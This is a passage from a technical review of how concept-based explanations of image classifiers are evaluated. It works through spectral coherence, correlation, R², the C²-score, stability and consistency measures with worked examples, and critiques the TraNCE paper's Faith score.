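Coherence comes from signal processing, which deals with quantities measured repeatedly over time. A textbook chapter by Kramer and Eden uses voltages from two electrodes on the surface of one person's brain, recorded 500 times a second for one second. If the two areas of the brain are coupled, a rhythm in one voltage should also appear in the other. Coherence measures how closely the two voltages are related at each frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1. To apply it to a classifier, Akpudo and colleagues treat the model's predictions as one signal and the explanation's predictions as the other.

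The calculation starts with the *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take a list of just two numbers, 10 and 8. Their sum is 18 and their difference is 2, and these contain the same information as the original pair, since 10 is (18 + 2)/2 and 8 is (18 − 2)/2. The sum describes the overall level of the list, and the difference describes its swing from one number to the next. For a list of $L$ numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{L-1}$, the transform is

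$$X(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} x_t\, e^{-2\pi i s t/L},$$

where $s$ is the number of full cycles that a wave completes within the list. $X(s)$ is a complex number, so it has a size and an angle. The size represents the strength of the wave, and the angle represents the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. When $L$ is 2, $X(0)$ is the sum and $X(1)$ is the difference.

Analysts cut a long signal into segments, usually subtract each segment's mean, which sets $X(0)$ to zero, and then transform each segment separately. With two images in a segment, only the difference between their scores remains, so the worked example needs no complex numbers. The model's scores form the segments (10, 8) and (6, 4), with differences of 2 and 2. A's scores form the segments (9, 9) and (7, 3), with differences of 0 and 4.

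The *spectral density* of a signal at one frequency is the squared size of its transform, averaged over the segments. (The full definition also multiplies by a constant, which cancels later.) The spectral density is (4 + 4)/2 = 4 for the model and (0 + 16)/2 = 8 for A.

The *cross-spectral density* does the same for two signals together. With $F_k$ and $\hat F_k$ for the transforms of the model's and the explanation's scores in segment $k$, and $K$ segments in all, it is

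$$G_{f\hat f}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(s)^{*}\,\hat F_k(s).$$

The star reverses the sign of $F_k$'s angle, so each product's angle is the difference between the two waves' angles. The products add up if that difference stays the same from segment to segment, and partly cancel if it varies. For A, the products are 2 × 0 and 2 × 4, which average 4.

Coherence is the squared size of the cross-spectral density divided by the product of the two spectral densities:

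$$\gamma^2(s) = \frac{|G_{f\hat f}(s)|^2}{G_{ff}(s)\,G_{\hat f\hat f}(s)}.$$

For A this gives 4²/(4 × 8) = 0.5. The other explanations work out as follows.

| | Differences in the two segments | Spectral density | Cross-spectral density with the model | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2, 2 | 4 | | |
| A (close) | 0, 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B (half scale) | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C (constant) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
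| D (reversed) | −2, −2 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

A had the best fidelity of the four, and here it gets the lowest score of the three that have one.

### A misprint in the published formula

The TraNCE paper prints the formula with different subscripts:

$$\gamma^2_{f,\hat f}(s) = \frac{|G_{ff}(s)|^2}{G_{ff}(s)\,G_{f\hat f}(s)}.$$

The paper's formula for coherence cannot be right. In the worked example, it gives 4²/(4 × 2) = 2 for B and −1 for D, although the paper states on the same line that the value lies between 0 and 1. SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, uses the standard formula, with the cross-spectral density in the numerator and the two signals' own spectral densities in the denominator.

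The derivation in the paper also leads to the standard formula. Pick any two real numbers $a$ and $b$, and turn the explanation's waves through an angle $\theta$ that cancels the angle of $G_{f\hat f}$. The average of $|aF_k + b\,e^{i\theta}\hat F_k|^2$ over the segments cannot be negative, because it is an average of squares. Multiplying it out gives

$$a^2 G_{ff} + 2ab\,|G_{f\hat f}| + b^2 G_{\hat f\hat f} \ge 0.$$

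A quadratic that is never negative has at most one real root, so its discriminant, $4|G_{f\hat f}|^2 - 4G_{ff}G_{\hat f\hat f}$, is at most zero. Therefore $|G_{f\hat f}|^2 \le G_{ff}G_{\hat f\hat f}$, and the standard ratio is at most 1. It equals 1 when the explanation's transform is the same multiple of the model's in every segment, whatever that multiple is.

### Scale, sign and delay

Doubling all of an explanation's scores multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of coherence by four, so coherence doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. This is why B gets a perfect score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change coherence either, because the evaluator subtracts the mean of each segment.

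A multiple can also be negative, and squaring removes the sign. D gets a perfect score even though a reader who relied on it would think the fourth image was the clearest example of the class and the first the weakest. Akpudo and colleagues link high coherence to a positive correlation between the two sets of predictions, but their formula gives the same score to an equally strong negative one. They would also accept an explanation with low fidelity if its coherence is high, so D would pass with a fidelity of 0.43 and a coherence of 1.

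Coherence ignores delays as well. If an explanation gives each image the score of the other image in its segment (8, 10, 4, 6), its differences are −2 and −2, so its coherence is 1. The same happens in longer segments if every score moves along one place and the last moves to the front, because this shifts each wave by the same angle in every segment. Ignoring delays is useful for brain recordings, where a rhythm may reach the second electrode slightly late, but with images it could hide a programming error that matches predictions to the wrong photographs.

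C is the only bad explanation that does not score well on coherence, but its score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Shanklin and colleagues note that a correlation-based measure also requires both quantities to vary. An evaluator who averages coherence over many classes and skips the undefined values would leave out the classes where the explanation failed most completely.

### The number of segments

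With a single segment there is nothing to average, so the numerator and denominator both equal $|F|^2|\hat F|^2$, and coherence is 1 at every frequency where both signals have nonzero power. For example, if we treat the model's four scores as one segment and compare them with the unrelated numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, two frequencies remain after subtracting the means, and coherence is 1 at both.

This can happen by accident. SciPy uses 256 values per segment by default, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. If the segment shrinks to fit, there is only one segment, and every explanation whose scores vary appears perfectly coherent with the model.

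Using several segments reduces the problem without removing it. *Time and frequency domain methods for quantifying common modulation of motor unit firing patterns*, a paper on muscle signals, notes that the estimate is biased and uses its known distribution to work out how high it can get when the true coherence is zero. For unrelated, normally distributed signals and $K$ segments that don't overlap, the estimate averages $1/K$ and exceeds $1 - \alpha^{1/(K-1)}$ with probability $\alpha$. Fifty images make ten segments of five. If the explanation's scores were unrelated to the model's, the estimated coherence would then average 0.10, and one time in twenty it would exceed 0.28 at a given frequency. *Connectivity Measures in EEG Microstructural Sleep Elements* also found that estimates from simulated brain signals could be high at frequencies with no real relationship, and that averaging over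 ten trials pushed those false values towards zero.

The two-segment scores in the worked example are therefore very noisy, so they illustrate the formula but don't measure how good the explanations are. An evaluator with few images can't easily fix this, because using more segments makes each one shorter, and short segments contain only a few frequencies.

### The order of the images

Voltage readings have an order because each follows the last, but photographs don't. An evaluator who shuffles the photographs changes which ones share a segment without changing the model or the explanation. Four images, for example, can be split into segments of two in three ways.

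| Images that share a segment | Model's differences | A's differences | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 0.8 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 1.0 |

This pattern arises because A scores the first and fourth images 1 too low and the second and third 1 too high. In the last pairing, the two images in each segment have the same error, so subtracting one score from the other (or subtracting the segment's mean) removes it, and A looks perfect. Someone could therefore improve A's score just by sorting the files.

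The same effect can occur on a larger scale. Suppose an evaluator lists the photographs class by class, so each segment contains one class. If the explanation scores every wolf 3 too high and every husky 3 too low, subtracting the segment means removes both errors. Shuffling the photographs would reveal them.

A random order is the fairest choice, but it makes the frequencies meaningless, since "one cycle every five images" doesn't describe anything about images in random order. With random ordering, the true coherence at every frequency is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Spectral coherence is then a noisy estimate of a number that the evaluator could compute directly, without segments.

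SciPy's default Hann window raises a similar problem. It shrinks the values near both ends of each segment to reduce distortions from cutting a continuous signal into pieces. When the values come from a list of photographs, the window gives some photographs less weight only because of their position in the list.

Akpudo and colleagues do not state the order of the images, the length of the segments, the window, or how they combine the values at different frequencies into one score. Readers can't reproduce the results from the paper without these settings. The accompanying code repository may contain them, but Akpudo and colleagues write there that they are still cleaning it up.

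### Prototypes and image regions

The TraNCE paper also calls an explanation coherent if the prototypes it finds for a class are consistent with the distinguishing regions of the image. Prototypes are training images that TraNCE picks to illustrate a concept, with the relevant region highlighted. For example, an explanation is coherent in this sense if the prototypes for its "ears" concept have ears highlighted and ears distinguish the class.

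The coherence formula uses only the model's predictions and the explanation's predictions, neither of which contains a prototype or an image region. If someone replaced the photographs that illustrate "ears" with photographs of tails, the concept scores, the rebuilt activations and the predictions would stay the same, and so would the coherence. A high coherence score therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the concepts are consistent. To test whether a concept picks out the same thing in every photograph, an evaluator has to examine the concept's own scores or highlighted regions.

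### Correlation, rank correlation and R²

Simpler measures can show whether two lists of predictions move together, and none of them depends on the order of the images. The most familiar is Pearson's correlation coefficient. With $z_i$ for the model's scores, $\hat z_i$ for the explanation's, and a bar for the average over the images,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(\hat z_i - \bar{\hat z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat z_i - \bar{\hat z})^2}}.$$

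The model's scores average 7 and differ from that average by 3, 1, −1 and −3. A's scores also average 7, and differ from it by 2, 2, 0 and −4. The products of these differences add up to 6 + 2 + 0 + 12 = 20, and their squares add up to 20 for the model and 24 for A, so $r$ is 20/√(20 × 24) = 0.91. Correlation has the same structure as coherence, but it uses every image at once and keeps the sign.

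*Rank correlation* applies the same formula to the images' positions in the ranking instead of their scores. It is 1 whenever the explanation puts the images in the model's order, even if the gaps between the scores are wrong. A gives the first two images the same score, so each gets rank 1.5, and the rank correlation is 0.95.

$R^2$, introduced earlier as a measure of fidelity, compares the explanation's squared errors with those of always guessing the model's average output. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze (2025)*, a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, describes using it to measure how closely a surrogate's predictions match the original model's. Unlike the other two measures, $R^2$ requires the scores themselves to match.

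| | Coherence (images in the original order) | Correlation | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (close) | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B (half scale) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.70 |
| C (constant) | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| D (reversed) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3.00 |

Correlation gives B the highest possible score, which fits Akpudo and colleagues' motive for adding coherence, and gives D the lowest. It also penalises the explanation that swaps neighbouring images, which gets 0.6. C's score is still undefined under both kinds of correlation, but $R^2$ gives it 0.

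Some papers use "R²" for the square of the correlation. This equals the $R^2$ in the table when the predictions come from a straight line fitted to the same data, but an explanation's predictions generally don't. The squared correlation is 1 for both B and D, although their $R^2$ values in the table are below zero. A paper that reports "R²" therefore needs to say which one it computed.

Unlike the relative error, all three measures stay the same if 10 is added to every logit in both the model and the explanation. But correlation and $R^2$ depend on how much the model's scores vary. Suppose the model had scored the four images 7.3, 7.1, 6.9 and 6.7, and the explanation had made the same errors as A: 1 too low, 1 too high, 1 too high and 1 too low. The relative error would still be 0.14, but the correlation would fall to 0.22 because the errors would be much larger than the differences between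 the model's scores.

Photographs of a single class often have similar logits, so a low correlation on them may only reflect that lack of variation. Adding photographs of other classes widens the range of logits and usually raises the correlation. In the cattle example, where half the photographs have no cow, the correlation between the network's logits and those of the "grass" explanation is 0.96. Like fidelity, correlation doesn't reveal when an explanation uses one concept in place of another.

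*ConceptSMILE* avoids part of this problem by deliberately altering images instead of relying on existing differences between test photographs. Its audit perturbs the image regions relevant to a concept and measures the change in the response for that concept. It reports Pearson's $r$ as its measure of faithfulness, where higher is better.

### When scale should count

Researchers who evaluate explanations of single predictions have faced the same choice between measuring how closely the predicted changes match the model's and measuring only how well the two correlate. Shanklin and colleagues compare two measures for explanations that give each input feature a number. *Explanation infidelity* is the squared error when these numbers are used to predict how far the model's score will fall when the features change. *Faithfulness correlation* is the correlation, across random sets of replaced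 features, between the fall in the score and the sum of the numbers for those features. An explanation that halved every feature's true contribution would do badly on the first and perfectly on the second.

Which measure is fairer depends on what readers will do with the numbers. Shanklin and colleagues' main case is the notice that a US lender must send when it denies someone credit. The notice must state the principal reasons, but it needn't describe how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

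Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved applicant among factors such as credit history, then naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for notices of a fixed length, this ranks the possible notices in the same order as a correlation would. The correlation is between how much the applicant's risk score falls when a group of factors switches to the approved applicant's values and what fraction of the notice's named factors are in that group. Since the notice contains no numbers, it can't have the wrong scale. The sign still matters, because a notice shouldn't name a factor that helped the applicant.

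CRAFT did badly under SURF at least partly because its importances are not meant as weights for reconstructing logits. Correlating its predictions with the network's for each class would show whether the concepts track the network's scores, without first finding the right multiplier. That would be nearly enough for a developer who wants to know why one photograph scores higher than another.

The scale of the predicted logits matters when readers compare classes or compute probabilities. B halves only the target class's logits, so it mislabels three of the four images. A correlation computed within one class cannot detect this. Halving the logits of both classes would preserve every label but change the probabilities. For the first image, the network's logits of 10 and 5.5 give 99% confidence, while logits of 5 and 2.75 would give 90%.

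Reporting the signed correlation alongside $R^2$ separates errors of scale from errors of pattern. B has a correlation of 1 and an $R^2$ of −1.70, so its predictions are off only by a multiplier, a constant or both. The error can then be identified by fitting a straight line from the explanation's scores to the model's, which gives a slope of 2 for B and −1 for D.

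## Whether the concepts are consistent

Fidelity, coherence and correlation compare predictions and don't test the concepts themselves. To test the concepts, evaluators ask whether they are consistent, but researchers use that word for three separate questions: whether a concept picks out the same thing in every image, whether repeating the extraction gives the same concepts, and whether images with the same explanation get the same prediction. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

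### Does a concept pick out the same thing in every image?

The most direct test is to ask people. In Zhang and colleagues' matching study, participants could do better than chance only if a concept's patches had something visible in common. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings instead. Their classifier, also called FaCT, contains a sparse autoencoder and makes every prediction from concept scores. Its layers also let an evaluator divide a concept's activation exactly among an image's pixels. The researchers showed 38 volunteers the ten images where a concept was most active and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent the concept seemed. Each volunteer saw a tenth of the study's figures, so about four people rated each figure. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts far higher than single channels of the same network.

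Other volunteers rated the same FaCT concepts without seeing which pixels were responsible. Highlighting the pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Concepts chosen for their low ratings tend to score higher with new raters, even without highlighting.

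Nobody can rate all 16,384 concepts in one of FaCT's layers by hand. Earlier automatic tests compared the highlighted region with object parts that people had outlined. Such a test would call a "grass" or "helmet" concept inconsistent, however well it worked, if the annotators had outlined only the parts of animals. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore proposed the C²-score, which replaces the outlines with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. To compute it, an evaluator

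1. runs each image through DINOv2 and enlarges the output, so that every pixel has a list of numbers describing what is there,
2. subtracts the average list over the whole dataset, because otherwise even unrelated things look somewhat alike,
3. averages the lists within each image, weighting each pixel by its share of the concept's activation,
4. compares these averages for every pair of images, giving more weight to images where the concept is strong, and
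5. subtracts the score of a random concept.

Write $\mathcal{E}(I)$ for the weighted average in image $I$, and $S_I$ for the concept's strength in that image, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. The fourth step is then

$$\text{consistency} = \sum_{I \ne J} S_I\, S_J \cos\big(\mathcal{E}(I), \mathcal{E}(J)\big).$$

Suppose the "ears" concept has strengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the four images of the worked example. It highlights ears in the first three and a tail in the fourth, and the DINOv2 lists for ears and tails have a cosine similarity of 0. Only the pairs among the first three images contribute, so the consistency is 2 × (0.12 + 0.08 + 0.06) = 0.52. If the concept instead highlighted the tail in the first image, where it is strongest, and ears in the other three, the consistency would be 0.22.

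If all four highlighted regions were ears, the formula would give 0.70 instead of 1, because it never pairs an image with itself. For $N$ images in which the concept is equally strong, the highest possible value is $1 - 1/N$. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the 5% of activating images where the concept is strongest, with a minimum of ten if there are that many, and drop concepts that are active in fewer than five. A perfectly consistent concept that appears in five images therefore gets at most 0.8, so the score is slightly biased against rare concepts.

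Subtracting the random concept's consistency matters most when a method finds separate concepts for each class, as CRAFT does. DINOv2 represents any two photographs of Chihuahuas similarly, whatever part of them a concept highlights. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave the random concept images from all classes, its consistency was 0.0005, but within one class it averaged 0.40. Without the subtraction, a class-specific method would average 0.40 even if its concepts were random.

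However, subtracting the chance level lowers the maximum score unevenly. A perfectly consistent class-specific concept can score only about 0.6, while one shared by all classes can score almost 1. The completeness score avoids this by also dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance, and the same could be done here. A class-specific concept with a raw consistency of 0.7 would then score (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5 instead of 0.3.

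| Network and layer | Single channels | FaCT's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third block of four, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, third block of four, birds | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, last block, birds | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's concepts also scored higher than CRAFT's, but the scores depend on how precisely the concepts were located as well as on their quality. The evaluators located FaCT's concepts pixel by pixel and CRAFT's by enlarging a coarse grid of concept scores. Enlarging the grid gives a blurred map that takes in some of the background, which lowers the score even if the concept is just as good.

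Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by comparing its ranking of late-layer concepts with each volunteer's ratings. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because each volunteer rated only about 23 late-layer figures and the question mixed interpretability with consistency. The score would also be low for a concept based on a distinction absent from DINOv2's output, even if people recognised the concept at once.

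### Using the score to compare methods

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used the C²-score to compare concept bottleneck models. Its method selects concepts one at a time from a pool of 8,192 produced by a sparse autoencoder, each time choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining disagreement with an ordinary classifier, the teacher. Averaged over six image datasets, this method kept 145 concepts and had a C²-score of 0.362, while random selection used 231 concepts and had a score of 0.272.

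They computed the score in two ways, which gave very different results for the same concepts. For ten dog breeds, the score was 0.341 when they used only the image patches where a concept was active and 0.105 when they used whole images. For skin lesions, the scores were 0.288 and 0.088. Rival bottleneck models produce one number per image, so only the whole-image version can be computed for them. Stammer and colleagues warn that the two versions are not directly comparable, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

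Text needs a different test because DINOv2 only takes images. Li, Jin and colleagues, whose ablation formula for language models appears above, also proposed an automatic measure of readability. It collects the pieces of text that most activate a concept and scores how closely related they are in meaning.

Stammer and colleagues instead had a language model write a one-sentence description of each concept from the documents that activated it most. Using only this description, the same model then rated how strongly each of 20 other documents would activate the concept. Ten of them actually did. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the true activations. On news articles, it was 0.469 for the selected concepts and 0.327 for a sample from the full pool. With a weaker teacher, the selected concepts scored lower than the pool, 0.094 against 0.157. The average score leaves out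 concepts whose correlation is undefined, for example because every document got the same rating. A concept whose description is vague enough to fit every document could therefore be left out instead of lowering the average.

### Does extraction give the same concepts again?

Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders start from random numbers or a first guess, and a different start can produce different concepts, as FACE's deletion scores for "golf" suggested. To measure *stability*, an evaluator runs the extraction twice on the same network and compares the concept directions.

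The two runs list their concepts in no particular order, so the evaluator first has to match them. For example, one run might give "ears", "snout" and "fur", and the other three unnamed directions, X, Y and Z. Evaluators usually match concepts by the cosine similarity between their vectors, which ignores the vectors' length.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Snout | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
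| Fur | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Taking the best match for each row gives an average of 0.90, but it uses X twice and ignores Y. If the evaluator forbids repeats and starts with the highest numbers, "fur" goes with Z, "ears" with X, and "snout" is left with Y, for an average of 0.72. The best one-to-one assignment pairs "ears" with Y and "snout" with X, and its average is 0.87. With $K$ concepts, directions $p_k$ in one run and $q_k$ in the other, the stability score is

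$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(p_k,\, q_{\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways of pairing the concepts one to one. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied this kind of score to FaCT's autoencoders on a DenseNet-121 and got 0.76 for an earlier layer and 0.70 for the last. They compare these with 0.5 for the same type of autoencoder, taken from *Archetypal SAE*, a 2025 paper by Fel, Lubana and colleagues. But the 0.5 came from autoencoders that differed only in their random start, on other networks and data, while FaCT's runs differed in how many concepts they could use at once. Some of FaCT's runs also ended with many concepts that were never active, or active almost everywhere, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues preferred runs with fewer of these when choosing a final version.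 Someone who sees only the chosen run wouldn't know how much the others varied.

A stability score also needs a baseline. In a layer with 1,024 channels, 16,384 random directions matched in this way would score roughly 0.1, so 0.70 is far above chance. But the directions in ICE and CRAFT have no negative entries, so even unrelated directions overlap. If the entries are the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers, two directions with many entries have a cosine similarity of about 0.64, so a score of 0.70 could be barely above chance.

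The score can also be too harsh. If one run produces a single "face" concept where the other produces "ears" and "snout", no one-to-one pairing will match them well, although the two runs may contain the same information. An average over all concepts gives a concept that hardly affects the prediction as much weight as the most important one, so an evaluator can report the average for the most important concepts separately.

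### Repeating the analysis or changing the image

When people fix the list of concepts in advance, the concepts can't change between runs, but their importances can. *ConceptSMILE* distinguishes consistency, which it defines as low variance across repeated analyses of the same image, from stability, which it defines as similar results after someone adds an irrelevant mark, such as a date or a hospital logo. Its audit covered 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Two systems detected the concepts: MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image.

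For repetition, the measure is the variance of a concept's importance over $R$ runs:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(a^{(r)} - \bar a\big)^2,$$

where $a^{(r)}$ is the importance in run $r$ and $\bar a$ is the average. No standard deviation in the audit was above 0.02. For added marks, the measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. If each explanation names three image regions and they share two, the index is 2/4 = 0.5.

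The two measures can give conflicting results. For MedSAM's optic disc on one dataset, the importances varied by only 0.003 between runs under one of the audit's two weightings. The Jaccard index was 0.98 after a date was added but 0.45 after a logo was added. An auditor who only repeated the analysis would have missed the effect of the logo. The Jaccard scale may be coarse here, because the audit cut each photograph into only about seven regions, so adding or removing one region can change the index substantially.

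A faithful explanation can change when a logo is added to an image. If the network has learned that photographs from one hospital tend to show disease, adding that hospital's logo changes its computation, so the explanation should change too. The evaluator should therefore record the network's output along with the explanation. A large change in the explanation is suspicious only if the output stays the same, and even then the network may have reached that output in a different way. *ConceptSMILE* cautions that its measures do not prove that a concept caused an output.

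### Do images with the same explanation get the same prediction?

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) use "consistency" to mean that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. For example, if a network that identifies habitats labels one photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra", it should also label any other photograph with that explanation "savannah". Their companion measure, sufficiency, is stricter because it requires the label "savannah" for every photograph that contains a zebra, even one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

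Let $f(x)$ be the network's label for an input $x$ and $e(x)$ its explanation. The local consistency at $x$ is the chance that another input with the same explanation has the same label:

$$m(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; e(x') = e(x)\big).$$

Global consistency is the average of $m(x)$ over all inputs. If 90% of the photographs explained by "contains a zebra" get the label "savannah" and 10% get "zoo", the average within that group is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

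This number is also the accuracy of a decoder that sees only the explanation and guesses each label as often as it occurs with that explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this decoder's error is never more than twice that of one that always guesses the most common label. Here the first decoder is wrong 18% of the time, and always guessing "savannah" would be wrong 10% of the time. Their consistency is therefore close to the completeness score discussed earlier. Both measure how well someone could recover a label from the explanation, but completeness uses the true label and consistency uses the network's.

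Dasgupta and colleagues designed the measure for explanations of single predictions. To use it with a shared set of concepts, an evaluator can treat each image's list of concept scores as its explanation. The concept directions and importances are the same for every image, so they add nothing to the comparison.

Concept scores are continuous, so two photographs will almost never have exactly the same list of scores. For each image, Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator computes the share of the other images with the same explanation that also have the same label. An image with a unique explanation counts as 0, so if no explanation repeats, the estimate is 0 even when the true consistency is 1. They prove that no estimator can solve this problem, because two explanation methods can give the same explanations on every finite sample while their true consistencies are 1 and 0.5.

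The evaluator therefore has to make the explanations coarser, for example by recording only whether each concept is present. Suppose in the worked example "ears" is present in all four images and "snout" only in the first two. The first two images share an explanation and a label, so each counts as 1. The third and fourth also share an explanation, but the network gives them different labels, so each counts as 0. The estimated consistency is 0.5.

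The result depends heavily on how the evaluator does this. Dasgupta and colleagues tested several ways on SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features so that the shares, plus a constant, add up to it. Two inputs with identical shares must get the same prediction, so SHAP's true consistency is 1. On census records, the estimate was 0.02 with unrounded numbers and 0.95 after rounding to one decimal place. On a chess dataset, the same rounding gave 0, and none of the five methods got above 0.35.

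Estimating consistency also takes more images when the explanations are finer. Ten concepts that are each either present or absent allow 1,024 explanations, and Dasgupta and colleagues' guarantee would require about 418,000 images to keep the mean squared error below 0.1. That is a worst case, and their experiments needed far fewer. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and a true consistency of 1, the estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300 examples.

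As with fidelity, an easy test set can also produce a high value. In the earlier example, 95% of the Chihuahua photographs get that label, so an explanation that is blank for every image has a consistency of 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905. An evaluator should therefore report the blank explanation's consistency next to the result.

### Does the name fit?

None of the measures of images and directions uses a concept's name, and a consistent concept can be misnamed. Stammer and colleagues had an automated agent name their concepts by generating and editing images and checking how the activations changed. It named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet". The highlighted regions were alike, since all showed a fixture with a handle, but several were probably the grips of chain saws, one of the ten classes in that dataset.

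In a concept bottleneck model, wrong names can enter during training. To learn a "boat" output, the model needs images labelled with and without boats. When nobody has labelled them, researchers often let a vision-language model supply substitute labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when mistakes in these labels do harm. Write $a(x)$ for the activations, $\pi(x)$ for the concept output, $c(x)$ for the true label and $\tilde c(x)$ for the substitute. With the usual losses, training on the substitutes ends when the average of $(\pi - \tilde c)\,a$ is zero. Training on the true labels would end when the average of $(\pi - c)\,a$ is zero. At the point where training on the substitutes ends,

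$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - c)\,a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - \tilde c)\,a\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a\big].$$

If the label errors $\tilde c - c$ are unrelated to the activations, the last term is zero and the model learns the same concept as it would from correct labels. But a vision-language model that labels every image containing water as "boat" makes errors that correlate with the activations for water, so the "boat" output becomes partly a water detector.

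They tested this on the synthetic images described earlier. The last column shows how often the correct rule for combining concepts into classes gives the right class.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept outputs correct | Right class by the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

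Once again, a classifier trained on the concept outputs hid the differences, with at least 99% of images right in all four cases.

Strictly speaking, random flips do not satisfy the condition either. A flip always replaces the true label with its opposite, so the error depends on the true label, which the activations reflect. With 25% flips, the best the model can learn is a probability of 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. These probabilities are wrong, but the yes-or-no answers are still right, which fits the 98% in the table.

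Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking label sources by the average correlation between their errors and the activations, with the lowest preferred. This would favor Grounding DINO at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. But Grounding DINO's concepts did worst under the correct rule, and DINOv3's did best of the three. The correlations are too close to rank the sources, and the size of the errors matters as well. Both calculations require true labels, so someone has to label at least a sample of images by hand.

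In the experiment, the directions learned from randomly flipped labels had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference directions, yet the outputs were 98% correct. When two runs learn different directions, evaluators should therefore also compare the concept scores on the same images.

### Consistent concepts that the network doesn't use

In the network that labels a photograph "cattle" when it contains a cow, the feature extractor may well respond to grass, because grass looks distinctive and fills much of many photographs. A factorisation would then find a "grass" direction in every run. All its patches would show grass, and everyone would name it correctly. The concept would therefore do well on the C²-score, on stability and on any test of its name. But if the final layer gives that direction a weight of zero for "cattle", the concept plays no part in the decision.

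Dasgupta and colleagues' measure doesn't reveal the mistake either. On the 100 photographs described earlier, the network assigns the label "cattle" to all 48 that contain grass and to 2 of the 52 that don't. If the explanation consists only of whether grass is present, the estimated consistency is 0.96. As before, revealing the mistake requires a deletion test or different photographs.

Conversely, a concept can matter to the network but mean little to people. Suppose the final layer relies on a direction that is active for folded ears in half the images and for collar tags in the other half. If there are many images, the direction is equally active in each, and ears and tags are unrelated in DINOv2, its consistency is about 0.5. A direction for folded ears alone would score nearly 1. Someone who chose concepts by their C²-score would pick the folded-ears direction and report half of what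 the network uses.

Stammer and colleagues' results suggest that faithfulness and consistency can conflict. They fine-tuned their autoencoder so that the teacher's output changed less when the teacher received the rebuilt activations, which should make the concepts more faithful to the teacher. The C²-score of the selected concepts rose on four datasets, but it fell from 0.388 to 0.341 on the dog breeds and from 0.464 to 0.431 on a mixture of animals and machines. On skin lesions, the bottleneck's accuracy went from 12.4 points below the teacher's to 2.2 points below, while the C²-score rose only from 0.263 to 0.288.

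In a more extreme example from FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few concepts in the earlier layers that were active in every image. Accuracy collapsed when they deleted these concepts. They suspect that the concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs to reconstruct any input. Because such a concept is present in every image, a person looking at its top images would find nothing to name. An explanation that left these concepts out would be easier to read, but it couldn't reproduce the network's predictions.

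## Combining the measures into one score

When two explanations are compared on fidelity, coherence, deletion and consistency, often neither is better on every measure. A combined score still ranks them, and a single number is easy to report in a table or an abstract. Akpudo and colleagues proposed such a score for concept-based explanations, the Faith score, in the TraNCE paper.

### The Faith score

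The score is the average of fidelity and spectral coherence:

$$\text{Faith} = \frac{\text{fidelity} + \text{coherence}}{2}.$$

Fidelity here has to mean one minus the relative error. The paper's formula gives the relative error itself, and with that value a perfect explanation would score (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, lower than the 0.75 for the half-scale explanation B from the worked example.

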